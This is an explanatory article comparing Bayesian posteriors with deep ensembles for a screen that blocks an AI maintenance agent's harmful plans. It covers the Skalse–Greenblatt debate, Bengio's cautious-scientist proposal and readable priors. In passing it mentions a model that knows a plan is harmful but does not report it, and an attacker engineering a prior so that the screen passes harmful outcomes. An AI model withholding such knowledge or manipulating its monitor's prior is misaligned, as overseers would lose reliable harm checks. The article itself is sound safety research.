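# Bayesian posteriors and neural-network ensembles: cost, guarantees, rare events and readable priors

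## Two ways to keep many hypotheses, and the dispute between them

Bayesian inference gives every candidate explanation of the data a weight and revises the weights as evidence comes in. A deep ensemble pursues a similar aim with less computation. An engineer trains several neural networks separately on the same data and averages their predictions. Both methods can show uncertainty where the data fit more than one explanation, which a single network often fails to do. AI safety researchers care about this because they want machines to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous, and a confident wrong answer could do serious harm. In 2024 Joar Skalse and Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a public comment thread about how much the full Bayesian method would add to an ensemble.

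The following example is used throughout. A company lets an AI agent maintain its computers. Before each job the agent writes a plan, and a separate program, the screen, estimates the probability that carrying it out would do harm. The screen blocks the plan if the estimate exceeds a threshold the company has chosen, and otherwise lets it go ahead. The threshold here is 25% to keep the arithmetic simple, but anyone worried about catastrophe would set it far lower. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a guardrail of this kind for AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

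### A posterior over three hypotheses

A hypothesis here is a complete candidate predictor, which assigns a probability of harm to any plan. It might be a neural network with fixed weights, or a theory written in words with numbers attached. The maintenance agent example uses three hypotheses. The backup hypothesis assigns a 90% chance of harm to plans that delete files when no backup exists, and 10% to all other plans. The hours hypothesis assigns 90% to plans that delete files during working hours, and 10% to all others. The chance hypothesis assigns 20% to every plan.

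The prior is the weight on each hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. Let it be 0.5 for backup, 0.3 for hours and 0.2 for chance. The data are two old records. One plan deleted files in working hours with no backup, and did harm. The other deleted files at night with a backup in place, and did none. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of those outcomes if the hypothesis were true. For backup it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for hours the same, and for chance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Bayes' rule then multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

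P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

where h is a hypothesis, D is the data and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The result is the posterior.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of harm from the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.9 |
| Hours | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.243 | 0.357 | 0.1 |
| Chance | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.2 |

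Now the agent proposes to delete files at night with no backup. The posterior predictive is the average of the three predictions weighted by the posterior, which is 0.596 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1 + 0.047 × 0.2, or about 58%, so the screen blocks the plan.

The two records have the same likelihood under the backup hypothesis as under the hours hypothesis, so the posterior keeps the prior ratio of five to three between them. A thousand more records of the same two kinds would nearly eliminate the chance hypothesis, and the estimate for the new plan would settle at 60%, but the ratio would still be five to three. Only a record of a different kind, such as a deletion at night without a backup, could distinguish the two hypotheses. The new plan is off-distribution in the sense that it is unlike anything in the data and the explanations that fit the data disagree about it.

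Ordinary training looks for a setting of the network that makes the data as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). The backup and hours rules tie by that standard. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that a learner judged this way can put all its probability on a single explanation without scoring worse. If training happens to settle on the hours rule, the screen estimates a 10% chance of harm and lets the plan through.

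The sum is easy to do on paper for three hypotheses, but for a neural network it runs over every possible setting of a vast number of weights, and nobody can compute it exactly. In practice, Bayesian methods for neural networks therefore always use an approximation. One family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws samples from the posterior by a guided random walk through the space of hypotheses.

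### Deep ensembles

The cost of those approximations was the motive for the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered it as a non-Bayesian alternative that needs few changes to normal training. Their recipe is short. Take M copies of a network, five by default. Give each copy its own random starting weights, train each on the whole training set in its own random order, and average the M predicted distributions with equal weight:

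p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

Here x is the input, y the outcome and θₘ the trained weights of network m. Each network outputs probabilities, and training uses a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The log probability of the observed outcome is such a score. (The recipe also includes an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed inputs, to smooth the predictions.)

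In the same paper, training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard way to make other kinds of model differ more, made the results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and deep networks do better with more data. The networks in a standard deep ensemble are therefore all trained on the same data, and they differ because of their random starts and the shuffling.

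Of five networks trained on the company's records, three might end up close to the backup rule and two close to the hours rule. Their average prediction for the new plan would then be (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 58%, the same as the posterior predictive. But all five might end up close to the hours rule, and the ensemble would then be as wrong as a single network.

The random starting weights of a deep ensemble act partly as a prior, although nobody writes that prior down. An untrained network with random weights already maps plans to probabilities, though not usefully. Across many random draws, a given architecture produces some kinds of function often and others almost never. This distribution over functions is fixed before any data arrive, as a prior is. If each draw were kept with probability proportional to its likelihood, the remaining draws would be samples from the posterior under that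 prior. Training instead starts from one draw and adjusts the weights until the function fits the data. Both theory and experiments address whether training produces roughly the same functions as this sampling would, at roughly the same rates.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished their ensembles from Bayesian averaging. They said that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis in the class is true and gradually selects it, while an ensemble combines models and might do better when none of them is true. They reported uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of the approximate Bayesian networks they compared, and higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the hypotheses are wrong about a new domain. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* later described an ensemble instead as an approximation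 to the Bayesian predictive distribution, often a closer one than variational inference gives, although variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior. If one accepts this description, an ensemble and a Bayesian learner approximate the same average and differ in how well they do so and how much computation they need.

### What Bengio wants the posterior for

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes the most ambitious use of many hypotheses in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He worries that a system's predictions of harm could be confidently wrong. He argues that a system that kept track of every plausible hypothesis, meaning every one with a high posterior probability, could act safely by refusing any action for which at least one of them predicts major harm. Provided the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, checking them all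 will catch any harm it predicts, so a check that finds none rules the harm out.

In symbols, the screen looks for a hypothesis H with

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

where a is the action and c its context. The quantity on the left is the posterior weight of H multiplied by the probability of harm under H. For the night-time deletion, the backup hypothesis alone scores 0.596 × 0.9, or about 0.54. This is a different rule from averaging. It searches for one sufficiently weighty objection and does not let the other hypotheses outvote it.

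All of this depends on the correct hypothesis being in the set. Bengio expects further training to correct slightly wrong weights in an approximate posterior. He considers it tolerable to include hypotheses that should be excluded, though this makes the system block too much. He sees leaving out a plausible hypothesis as the serious danger, because the system can then be confidently wrong about harm. Sampling from the system will not expose the omission, because it hardly ever generates a hypothesis to which it gives almost no weight. He proposes searching for missing hypotheses with a second, more exploratory generator. He also wants a language of hypotheses into which people can translate existing human theories, so that at least those are not left out.

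To approximate the posterior, he relies on amortised inference, which means training a network once so that each later query about the posterior takes a single pass. The method is attractive because more computing power improves the approximation without new data, and he hopes for bounds on harm that tighten as computing power grows.

Most earlier work on Bayesian deep learning tried to represent a posterior over a network's weights. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead propose a network that generates explanatory theories of cause and effect, and a posterior over those theories, with a prior that favours short ones. Random starting weights supply a different prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

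### The 2024 exchange

The dispute arose from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio. The paper called for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees would rest on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system keeps to the specification. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, Greenblatt wrote that he was excited about finding readable hypotheses that predict well, but that the Bayesian aspect of Bengio's programme did not seem to add much. He said he was no expert on the programme and might have details wrong.

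Skalse replied that the Bayesian part was a core advantage, arguably as important as readable hypotheses. He saw most safety problems as cases where a model behaves as intended on its training data but generalises badly in a new situation. Ordinary machine learning has no straightforward defence against this because it holds a single hypothesis at a time. A Bayesian learner might misgeneralise less often, or at least give some sign when it is about to.

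That describes one network fairly well but doesn't describe an ensemble at all, and Greenblatt focused on this difference. He asked whether training five networks helps and, if it doesn't, why drawing five samples from the posterior would. Perhaps the method needs a million samples, but a screen cautious enough to cover a million models may never let anything through. He also asked which prior his opponent had in mind. He expected the prior that comes with neural networks to give little gain over an ensemble. With a better prior, an engineer could presumably get roughly the same effect by adding a penalty to ordinary training.

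Skalse answered with examples of a network that was trained to tell types of tank apart but learned to tell night from day, and an agent that was trained to collect coins but learned to go right. In both examples, several patterns fit the training data, and the network gives one of them far more weight than it deserves. He said that ensembles of five networks do not seem to help very much in practice, though he gave no figures. He thought the prior was less of a problem than the need to keep track of all the plausible alternatives.

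He answered the worry about a million models with an analogy. If a building is picked at random from anywhere on earth, the probability of any particular floor plan is below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a door. Similarly, a learner can be unsure of every complete hypothesis but sure of a feature that most of them share. This reply works well if the screen averages over hypotheses. It fits less well with Bengio's rule, because each of a million equally weighted hypotheses would fall below the threshold even if all of them predicted harm.

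Greenblatt doubted that keeping the alternatives is enough. He pointed out that the posterior will itself contain many networks with the same spurious correlation, and that whether the uncertainty comes out right depends on the prior. The maintenance agent example supports him. With the prior changed to 0.01 for backup, 0.79 for hours and 0.2 for chance, the same update still keeps every hypothesis and is still calculated perfectly, but the estimate for the night-time deletion drops from 58% to 11%, and the screen allows it. A posterior prevents an explanation that fits from being forgotten, but it doesn't help if the prior gave that explanation hardly any weight.

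The two also worry about different failures. Greenblatt expects confusions like the tank-and-daylight case to fade as models improve. He worries more about a model that in some sense knows a plan is harmful but does not report it, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. He saw no reason a posterior would help with that more than an ensemble would.

At this point Skalse narrowed his claim. He was not saying that Bayesian methods solve generalisation in practice, and he had been very sceptical of them himself until he talked with Bengio. He agreed that a Bayesian learner with the neural-network prior should, in the limit, behave very much like a large ensemble. But there could still be advantages to an explicitly Bayesian method, and he listed four off the top of his head:

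1. A good approximation to the posterior may take an extremely large ensemble, where the Bayesian learner needs far fewer resources.
2. Learning-theoretic guarantees may be easier to prove for the Bayesian learner.
3. The Bayesian learner may make it easier to condition on events with a very small posterior probability, such as the execution of a particular complex plan.
4. The Bayesian learner may have a prior that is easier to interpret or to reprogram.

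Whether any of this comes true in practice was, he said, "a matter of speculation until we have a concrete algorithm to analyse".

Greenblatt answered that the hope seemed to have two steps. The first is to work out how to sample approximately from the posterior, perhaps with GFlowNets, which are networks trained to generate objects with probability proportional to a given score. The second is to do something further that makes the samples useful on unfamiliar inputs. He had not seen anyone explain what the second step was or why it needed the sampling. He found the first three of the four advantages neither promising nor important, though he did not argue the point there. He thought the fourth would be useful but did not see how Bayesian inference was relevant to it. If we had readable predictors that could reason well about the world, he thought, an ensemble of them would surely get most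 of the benefit, and the hard part is making the predictors readable.

### The four claims in a form that someone can test

Greenblatt's question about the prior matters for testing because, if a Bayesian learner with a well-chosen prior beats an ensemble of ordinary networks, the prior may be the reason. A fair test of the claims about cost, proofs and improbable events has to give both methods the same hypotheses and, as nearly as possible, the same prior.

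To test which method uses compute more efficiently, researchers could give both the same architecture, data and computing budget. One method would use the budget to train as many separate networks as possible, and the other would use it to approximate the posterior directly. Researchers would then compare both results with a reference calculation that uses enough compute to be trusted. Skalse's claim holds if the direct method comes closer to the reference. The company would also want to know whether coming closer to the posterior improves the screen's predictions, which it may not do if every hypothesis in the class is false.

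"Easier to prove" is hard to measure. A more precise claim would be that a theorem bounds how often the screen passes a harmful plan when it uses the posterior, and that no equivalent theorem exists for an ensemble of the same hypotheses. The theorem's assumptions must also hold for a system that someone could build, because a proof about the exact posterior may not hold for an approximation of it.

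Suppose the company's model predicts everything that happens on its network, including what the agent does, and assigns nearly all its probability to ordinary days. The company wants to know what would follow if the agent carried out a particular forty-step plan, which the model gives a one-in-a-billion chance. Running the model forward until that plan appeared would take about a billion runs. The claim is that an explicit Bayesian learner can answer with less error than an ensemble for the same computing budget, and one can check this in a toy world small enough for an exact answer. How likely a plan is to run is separate from how likely it is to cause harm once it does. The forty-step plan may be almost certain to do damage if it runs, while a routine plan that runs every night may do damage once in ten thousand runs.

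Testing the claim about the prior requires people as well as machines. Participants could read the prior and predict what the screen will do with unfamiliar plans. They could also change the prior, say by doubling the weight on the backup hypothesis, and see whether the decisions change as they intended. Comparing a readable Bayesian learner only with an ensemble of opaque networks would not answer Greenblatt. The comparison also needs an ensemble built from the same readable hypotheses. If people can predict and steer that ensemble just as well, the advantage comes from the hypotheses and not from the posterior.

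## Choosing a prior that people can read and change

Skalse's fourth claim concerns the first practical step, because whoever builds the screen has to choose a prior before doing anything else. In the maintenance example, cutting the prior on the backup hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.01 changed the plan from blocked to allowed, and anyone who looked at the three-row table of priors could have seen the danger. A network with millions of weights has no such table, and researchers have tried several substitutes.

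### Why a prior over weights is hard to read

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network puts an independent Gaussian (a bell curve centred on zero) on every weight:

p(w) ∝ exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and τ sets how far from zero a weight typically lies. An engineer can write this down with one number. It is also familiar from ordinary training. As Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, set out, any penalty λR(w) that engineers add to the training loss corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λR(w)), and the Gaussian corresponds to the standard penalty on large weights.

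Working out which functions this prior favours is much harder. Kobialka and colleagues study a tiny network that helps explain why. It takes one input x, has M hidden units and outputs (Σ w₁ₘw₂ₘ)x. Every function it can express is a straight line through the origin, fully described by its slope, yet the network has 2M weights. Doubling one weight and halving the other weight in the same hidden unit leaves the line unchanged but generally changes the prior density. The prior on the slope also depends on the size of the network, even when the prior on each weight stays the same. With τ = 1, the slope has a standard deviation of 1 with one hidden unit and 10 with a hundred.

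The company would want to know how likely its screen is, before seeing any data, to rate a night-time deletion as harmful. It can't read that probability off the value of τ. Drawing random weights and looking at the outputs is a useful check, but it covers only the inputs someone thinks to try. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, calls it "virtually impossible" to formulate a good prior on weights, because the weights have no interpretation.

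Kobialka and colleagues are more positive and recommend the Gaussian prior. It is unchanged by some of the network's symmetries, and in networks with more units than the task needs, each weight's posterior stays close to the prior. This makes the weights easier to understand in advance, but the company needs to predict decisions about plans.

In one case, a prior over weights becomes a readable prior over functions. Radford Neal proved that a network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows wider, a result that *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) recounts. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

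### Priors over functions

An engineer can also start from the Gaussian process and make the network fit it. A Gaussian process is defined mainly by its kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Different kernels can favour functions that change slowly or functions that repeat. If the company knows that the load on its servers follows a weekly cycle, it can write that cycle directly into the kernel.

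*Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) argues that priors on functions are generally easier to interpret than priors on weights, because they control the functions' shape, variability and smoothness. Its method adjusts the weight prior and the activation functions (the non-linear step inside each unit) until random draws of the network resemble draws from a chosen random process. The method in *laplax* places a Gaussian process prior directly on the network's outputs. In its demonstration, a prior for repeating functions improved predictions.

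Kernels express smoothness and repetition well, but a kernel alone can't enforce a rule such as "harm never falls as the dose rises", because an ordinary Gaussian process gives some probability to functions that fall.

### Priors written as simulators

A prior can also be a program that generates data. Prior-data fitted networks are trained on datasets from such a program, and TabPFN and TabICL are two families of these networks built for tables of data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The program draws a task, meaning a relation between inputs and outcomes, and then a dataset that follows it. The network receives the dataset and the inputs of one further case, and predicts that case's outcome. Training on a very large number of simulated datasets improves the log probability the network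 gives to the true outcome. The company can then feed in its real records with a new plan and get an answer in a single pass, without changing any weights.

The posterior enters through the scoring rule. Averaged over the simulator's datasets, the best possible log score belongs to the posterior predictive under the prior that the simulator defines. Any other predictor q has a higher expected loss, by exactly

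E[KL(π ‖ q)] ≥ 0

where π is the posterior predictive and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from π and is zero only when they agree. Hülskamp and colleagues found that trained networks usually come close to this target.

This approach fits Skalse's word "reprogram" best. To add a new cause of harm, a programmer edits the simulator and retrains the network. Retraining is a drawback compared with the three-hypothesis example, where changing the prior takes a minute with a pocket calculator.

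Reading the simulator's code is also not enough to predict the screen on every task. Hülskamp and colleagues divide real tasks into those the simulator could have generated and those it could not. For the second group, there is no posterior for the network to match and training does not constrain its answers, so even someone who has read all the code can't tell what those answers will be. Hülskamp and colleagues expect separately trained networks to disagree more on these tasks, although a network can also generalise well beyond its prior.

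### One rule written in three ways

Suppose the company believes that the chance of harm never falls as the dose rises, where the dose is the number of servers a plan restarts at once. The dose can be small, medium or large, and the chance of harm at each dose can be 10%, 50% or 90%. A hypothesis is a table that gives one of these chances for each dose. There are 27 possible tables, and in ten of them the chance never falls as the dose rises. The company has enough old records to establish that the chance is 10% for small restarts and 50% for medium ones, but nobody has ever tried a large restart.

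Suppose we use no rule and give all 27 tables equal weight. The records rule out all but three tables, which list 10%, 50% and 90% for the large dose, so the estimate is their average, 50%.

A function prior can give equal weight to the ten tables that never fall and zero to the others. The records then leave two tables, with 50% and 90% for the large dose, so the posterior predictive is 70%. The rule is easy to check because the forbidden tables have zero weight, but for the same reason no amount of data can overturn it, even if it is wrong.

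A simulator needs code that produces only tables that never fall. An easy way is to draw three levels at random and sort them. This obeys the rule just as strictly, but it doesn't give the ten tables equal weight. Of the 27 equally likely draws, six sort into 10–50–90 and three into 10–50–50, so a further rise is twice as likely as a level stretch, which the programmer may not have intended. A network that learned the posterior perfectly would therefore estimate (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 9, or about 77%.

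*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in causal estimates. The synthetic datasets carry an implicit prior on whatever quantity the user asks about, and that prior can bias the answer where it differs from reality.

The rule can also become a penalty. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) uses one to predict wear in electronic components, where damage can only accumulate. For a single input its loss has the form

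L = L_data + λ · average of max(0, −∂f/∂x)²

where L_data measures the misfit to the data, f is the network's estimate, x is the dose and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero wherever the estimate rises or stays level. It acts only during training, so the finished network costs no more to run.

For example, an ensemble might have three very simple networks, each of which stores a separate number for each dose. Before training, their numbers for the large dose are 10%, 50% and 90%. The penalty averages over the recorded plans, none of which is large, so training doesn't change these numbers and the ensemble estimates 50%, as if there were no rule. The engineer can fix this by also applying the penalty to made-up large plans, which requires no record of their outcomes. Training then raises the 10% to 50%, where the penalty vanishes, and leaves the other two numbers unchanged,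 so the ensemble's estimate rises to about 63%.

| Form of the rule | Estimate for the large dose | Lowest estimate from any one table or network |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 10% |
| Function prior, equal weights | 70% | 50% |
| Simulator that sorts its draws | 77% | 50% |
| Penalty at recorded doses only | 50% | 10% |
| Penalty at the large dose too | 63% | 50% |

The function prior and the full penalty differ because Bayesian updating discards a table that breaks the rule, while training changes the table until it just satisfies the rule. This difference matters less to the company than whether the rule covers the large dose, because all five averages are above the company's 25% threshold. Without the rule at the large dose, however, every network in an ensemble might happen to start at 10%, and the plan would pass the screen.

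Real networks share weights between doses, so fitting the small restarts also changes the estimate for large ones, in ways nobody specified. An engineer who wants certainty can build the rule into the network. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses networks that square each weight before applying it. This prevents any effective weight from being negative, so the output cannot fall as the input rises. Such networks can still approximate any function that never falls. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method that applies this restriction only to chosen inputs and adds no trainable parameters.

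### Priors over programs and sentences

Much of what the company knows isn't about the shape of a curve. It is about causes, such as the fact that deleting a file does lasting damage only if no copy exists. The prior over theories that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 falls exponentially with length:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

where L(h) is the number of bits it takes to write theory h in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the weight.

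The rule's effect depends on the language, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question. Suppose the language has a word for working hours but needs ten extra bits to express that a file has no backup. The hours hypothesis then starts with about a thousand times the weight of the backup hypothesis. Both fit the two old records equally well, so, leaving the chance hypothesis aside, the estimate for the night-time deletion drops to about 10% and the screen allows it. Adding a word for backups would fix this, but it would also change the prior, which may not be obvious.

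*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea with causal models. A causal model states which variables directly influence each variable, and how those influences and some random noise determine its value. Each model is both a program and a claim that the program's equations hold. Every model gets some prior probability, and the authors intend to give shorter ones more. In principle, a person could look through such a model for the link from missing backups to harm.

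Working out how much weight an idea has is harder. Many programs can express the same causal model, so the weight on any one program may be a small part of the model's total, and the system has to learn which programs are equivalent. Some models also differ only in ways that no data could settle, such as whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way round.

The variables in this design are sentences in ordinary language, each either true or false. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, which is developing the design, likens the result to a network of theories that people can query. A preparation step keeps claims separate from facts. If an administrator writes in an email that the backup finished, the data record that the administrator wrote this, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. The 2026 paper lists requirements for this step but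 gives no finished algorithm.

The same paper warns that someone might engineer the prior so that the posterior leads to harmful outcomes. A prior that is easy to reprogram also makes this easier. In the maintenance example, an attacker would need to change only the prior weights.

Researchers have tried smaller versions of these ideas. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent that learns games keeps a posterior over programs that state the rules and objectives:

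P(T | E, L) ∝ P(T) P(E | T) P(L | T)

Here T is a theory of the game, E is the agent's experience and L is advice in words. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a speaker who believed T would give that advice. The advice is formally evidence, but if it arrives before the agent has played, P(T) P(L | T) works like a new prior, so giving advice can have the same effect as editing the prior. The person giving the advice doesn't control how much the prior changes, because that depends on the language model.

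*WorldLLM* (2025) also searches for theories by Bayesian inference, but its theories are written in natural language and go into the prompt of another language model. They are meant to improve that model's predictions and need not be correct. Someone could understand such a theory and still misjudge its effect, which depends on how an opaque model responds to the wording.

### A readable Bayesian network against a deep ensemble

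Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, tested a network with a readable structure against deep ensembles. Their Bayesian-TPNN adds up components that each use only a few inputs:

f(x) = Σ βₖ φ(x; Sₖ, θₖ), for k = 1 to K

K is the number of components, Sₖ is the set of inputs that component k uses, φ is a small smooth function with its own parameters θₖ, and βₖ scales its contribution. In the company's screen, one component might depend on the time of day and another on deletion and backup status together. A person can plot components like these.

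The prior covers this structure as well as the numbers. It gives K components a weight proportional to n^(−C₀K), where n is the number of data points and C₀ is a setting, so a larger C₀ favours fewer components. Another part of the prior covers how many inputs each component uses. With the paper's settings, the prior probability is about 76% for one input, 21% for two and 2% for three. Someone who knows the subject could disagree with those figures, but would find it hard to disagree with a value of τ.

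The table gives averages over five random splits of each dataset. RMSE measures the typical size of the errors, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so higher is better, and random guessing gives 0.5. ANOVA-TPNN uses the same building blocks but fits a single model by ordinary training, with at most two inputs per component.

| Dataset | Measure | Bayesian-TPNN | Deep ensemble | ANOVA-TPNN |
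|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | RMSE | 2.053 | 2.121 | 2.051 |
| Boston | RMSE | 3.654 | 3.922 | 3.671 |
| MPG | RMSE | 2.386 | 2.257 | 2.623 |
| Servo | RMSE | 0.351 | 0.398 | 0.594 |
| FICO | AUROC | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.802 |
| Breast | AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Churn | AUROC | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.848 |
| Madelon | AUROC | 0.854 | 0.616 | 0.587 |

Bayesian-TPNN beats the ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, mostly by small margins. It is ahead on five datasets on each of two measures of how good the uncertainty estimates are. Park and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which seems right. Using a readable structure reduced accuracy little or not at all on these datasets, although they are small, with at most about 10,000 rows.

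Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 inputs, most of them useless, is the exception. The most important component that Bayesian-TPNN found there combines four inputs. Ordinary training would need a separate network for every candidate set of inputs, or 125,250 networks for single inputs and pairs alone. Bayesian-TPNN instead uses MCMC to add, remove and swap inputs. A separately trained tree model suggested which inputs to try. Without those suggestions, Bayesian-TPNN's AUROC fell to 0.739, still well above the ensemble's.

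The deep ensembles here consisted of opaque networks. ANOVA-TPNN is closer to the baseline Greenblatt would want, and it nearly matches Bayesian-TPNN on five of the eight datasets, but Park and colleagues did not test an ensemble of ANOVA-TPNNs.

They did make one small edit to a prior. On the Abalone data, raising C₀ reduced the number of components, as intended, but also increased the error. They had designed this setting themselves, and it controls the model's complexity rather than expressing a belief about what causes harm. There seems to be no published study in which people read a prior and predicted what a system would do on unfamiliar cases, or changed the prior and checked whether the decisions changed as they wished. The part of Skalse's fourth claim that concerns people is therefore still largely untested.

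### Would an ensemble of readable predictors do as well?

Greenblatt's two suggestions, regularising ordinary training to match a better prior and using an ensemble of readable predictors, need separate answers.

Regularising works for simple rules, such as monotone trends. *DIM* (2025) adds a penalty for breaking a monotone trend to the loss of ordinary networks, without changing their architecture, and reports reductions in mean squared error of up to 30%. *LucidAtlas* (2025) uses a readable network that sums separate curves, and guarantees that chosen curves never fall. This guarantee comes from the network's architecture and needs no posterior.

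Engineers can specify a prior over whole functions, not just single rules. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that when ensembles use priors on weights, it is unclear what functions those priors produce. It proposes training a network to reproduce random functions from a chosen process, freezing it, and adding the output of a second network that learns from the data. A penalty on the second network's weights controls how far the combined output can move from the frozen function. The method needs only samples from the process, so even a simulator with no formula for its probabilities might work.

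Matching a prior by training can still fail in two ways. First, as the restart example shows, a penalty can enforce a rule exactly and still give the wrong spread among the functions that obey it. Second, a rule may have no usable penalty. Gradient training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, but the length of the shortest program that expresses a theory doesn't, and nobody knows how to calculate it for an ordinary network. Park and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. They turned to MCMC because gradient descent cannot adjust the number of components or the choice of inputs. Greenblatt could reply that any good search would do, and that the best results of several searches would again form an ensemble. That seems fair, but the engineer then has to design the search instead of just adding a term to the loss.

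His point about readable predictors is stronger. If the company averages the backup and hours rules with equal weight, it gets 50% for the night-time deletion, against 58% from the original posterior, and blocks the plan either way. With the bad prior, which gave the backup rule only 0.01, the posterior estimate was 11%, while the average is still 50%. The ensemble is safer here because it doesn't use the bad prior.

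Equal weights work less well when there are many rules. Suppose a thousand readable rules all fit the records, and only the backup rule gives a high chance of harm for the night-time deletion. The backup rule then barely raises the average, even if every engineer thinks it is the most plausible. The engineers could give it more weight by hand, but the ensemble would then have an explicit prior. If they also reweighted the rules by how well each one fit new records, they would be computing a posterior.

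## Whether training an ensemble samples from the posterior

In 2024 Skalse conceded, and Greenblatt assumed, that a very large ensemble behaves much like a Bayesian learner with the neural-network prior. If they are right, an engineer can always improve a poor approximation to the posterior by training more networks. This works only if training draws the networks from the posterior, or from something close to it. For a model with one weight and one observation, we can check whether it does with a few lines of algebra.

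### One weight and one observation

Let w be the average change in server load that a certain kind of plan causes, in some convenient unit. The prior on w is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone runs one such plan and measures a change of y = 2, with measurement noise of variance 1. Prior times likelihood gives

p(w | y) ∝ exp(−w²/2) · exp(−(2 − w)²/2) ∝ exp(−(w − 1)²)

which is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2.

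Ordinary training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty. The penalty that matches this prior is w²/2, so the loss is

L(w) = (2 − w)²/2 + w²/2 = (w − 1)² + 1

The only minimum is at w = 1, and gradient descent takes every member there from any starting weight. An ensemble of a thousand members therefore has the correct mean but no spread, while the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.71. If an average change above 2 would overload the server, the posterior probability of an overload is about 8%, but no member of the ensemble predicts one.

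A small change to the training fixes this. Each member draws its own value w̃ from the prior and its own noisy copy of the observation, ỹ = 2 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1. It then minimises

(ỹ − w)²/2 + (w − w̃)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (ỹ + w̃)/2. The average over members is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The sum of two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so each member is an exact sample from the posterior. Both kinds of randomness are needed, because either alone gives a variance of only 1/4.

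Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for linear regression with any number of weights, provided the prior and noise are Gaussian. They also gave a second version of the recipe, in which each member adds a trained function to a frozen random one, as in the 2025 method for molecular designs, and fits the sum to the noisy data. The two versions are equivalent in the linear case. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that neither gives exact posterior samples for a nonlinear network, but the second worked significantly better in their experiments with agents that learn from rewards. They suspect this is because a network has an enormous number of weights and only a few outputs, so it makes more sense to express prior beliefs about the outputs.

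In their motivating problem, an agent has never received a reward, so the members of its ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, and then the agent has no reason to explore. Similarly, in the company's screen, if every old record is harmless, all the members of an ordinary ensemble can fit the records by predicting no harm for any plan. Giving each member a different fixed random function makes them likely to disagree about plans that are unlike the records.

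### Very wide networks

Ordinary ensembles of networks show some spread because the data leave many of a network's weights undetermined. The same happens in a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the only observation is at x = (1, 0) and has no noise. Gradient descent changes w₁ until the model fits and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The observation carries no information about w₂, so the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior. If the starting values are drawn from the prior, plain training therefore gives exact posterior samples in this example, without a penalty or noisy copies.

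This example is relevant because very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training. Each weight moves so little that the output changes nearly in proportion to the movement. Even so, an ensemble of wide networks doesn't sample from a posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why, building on earlier work.

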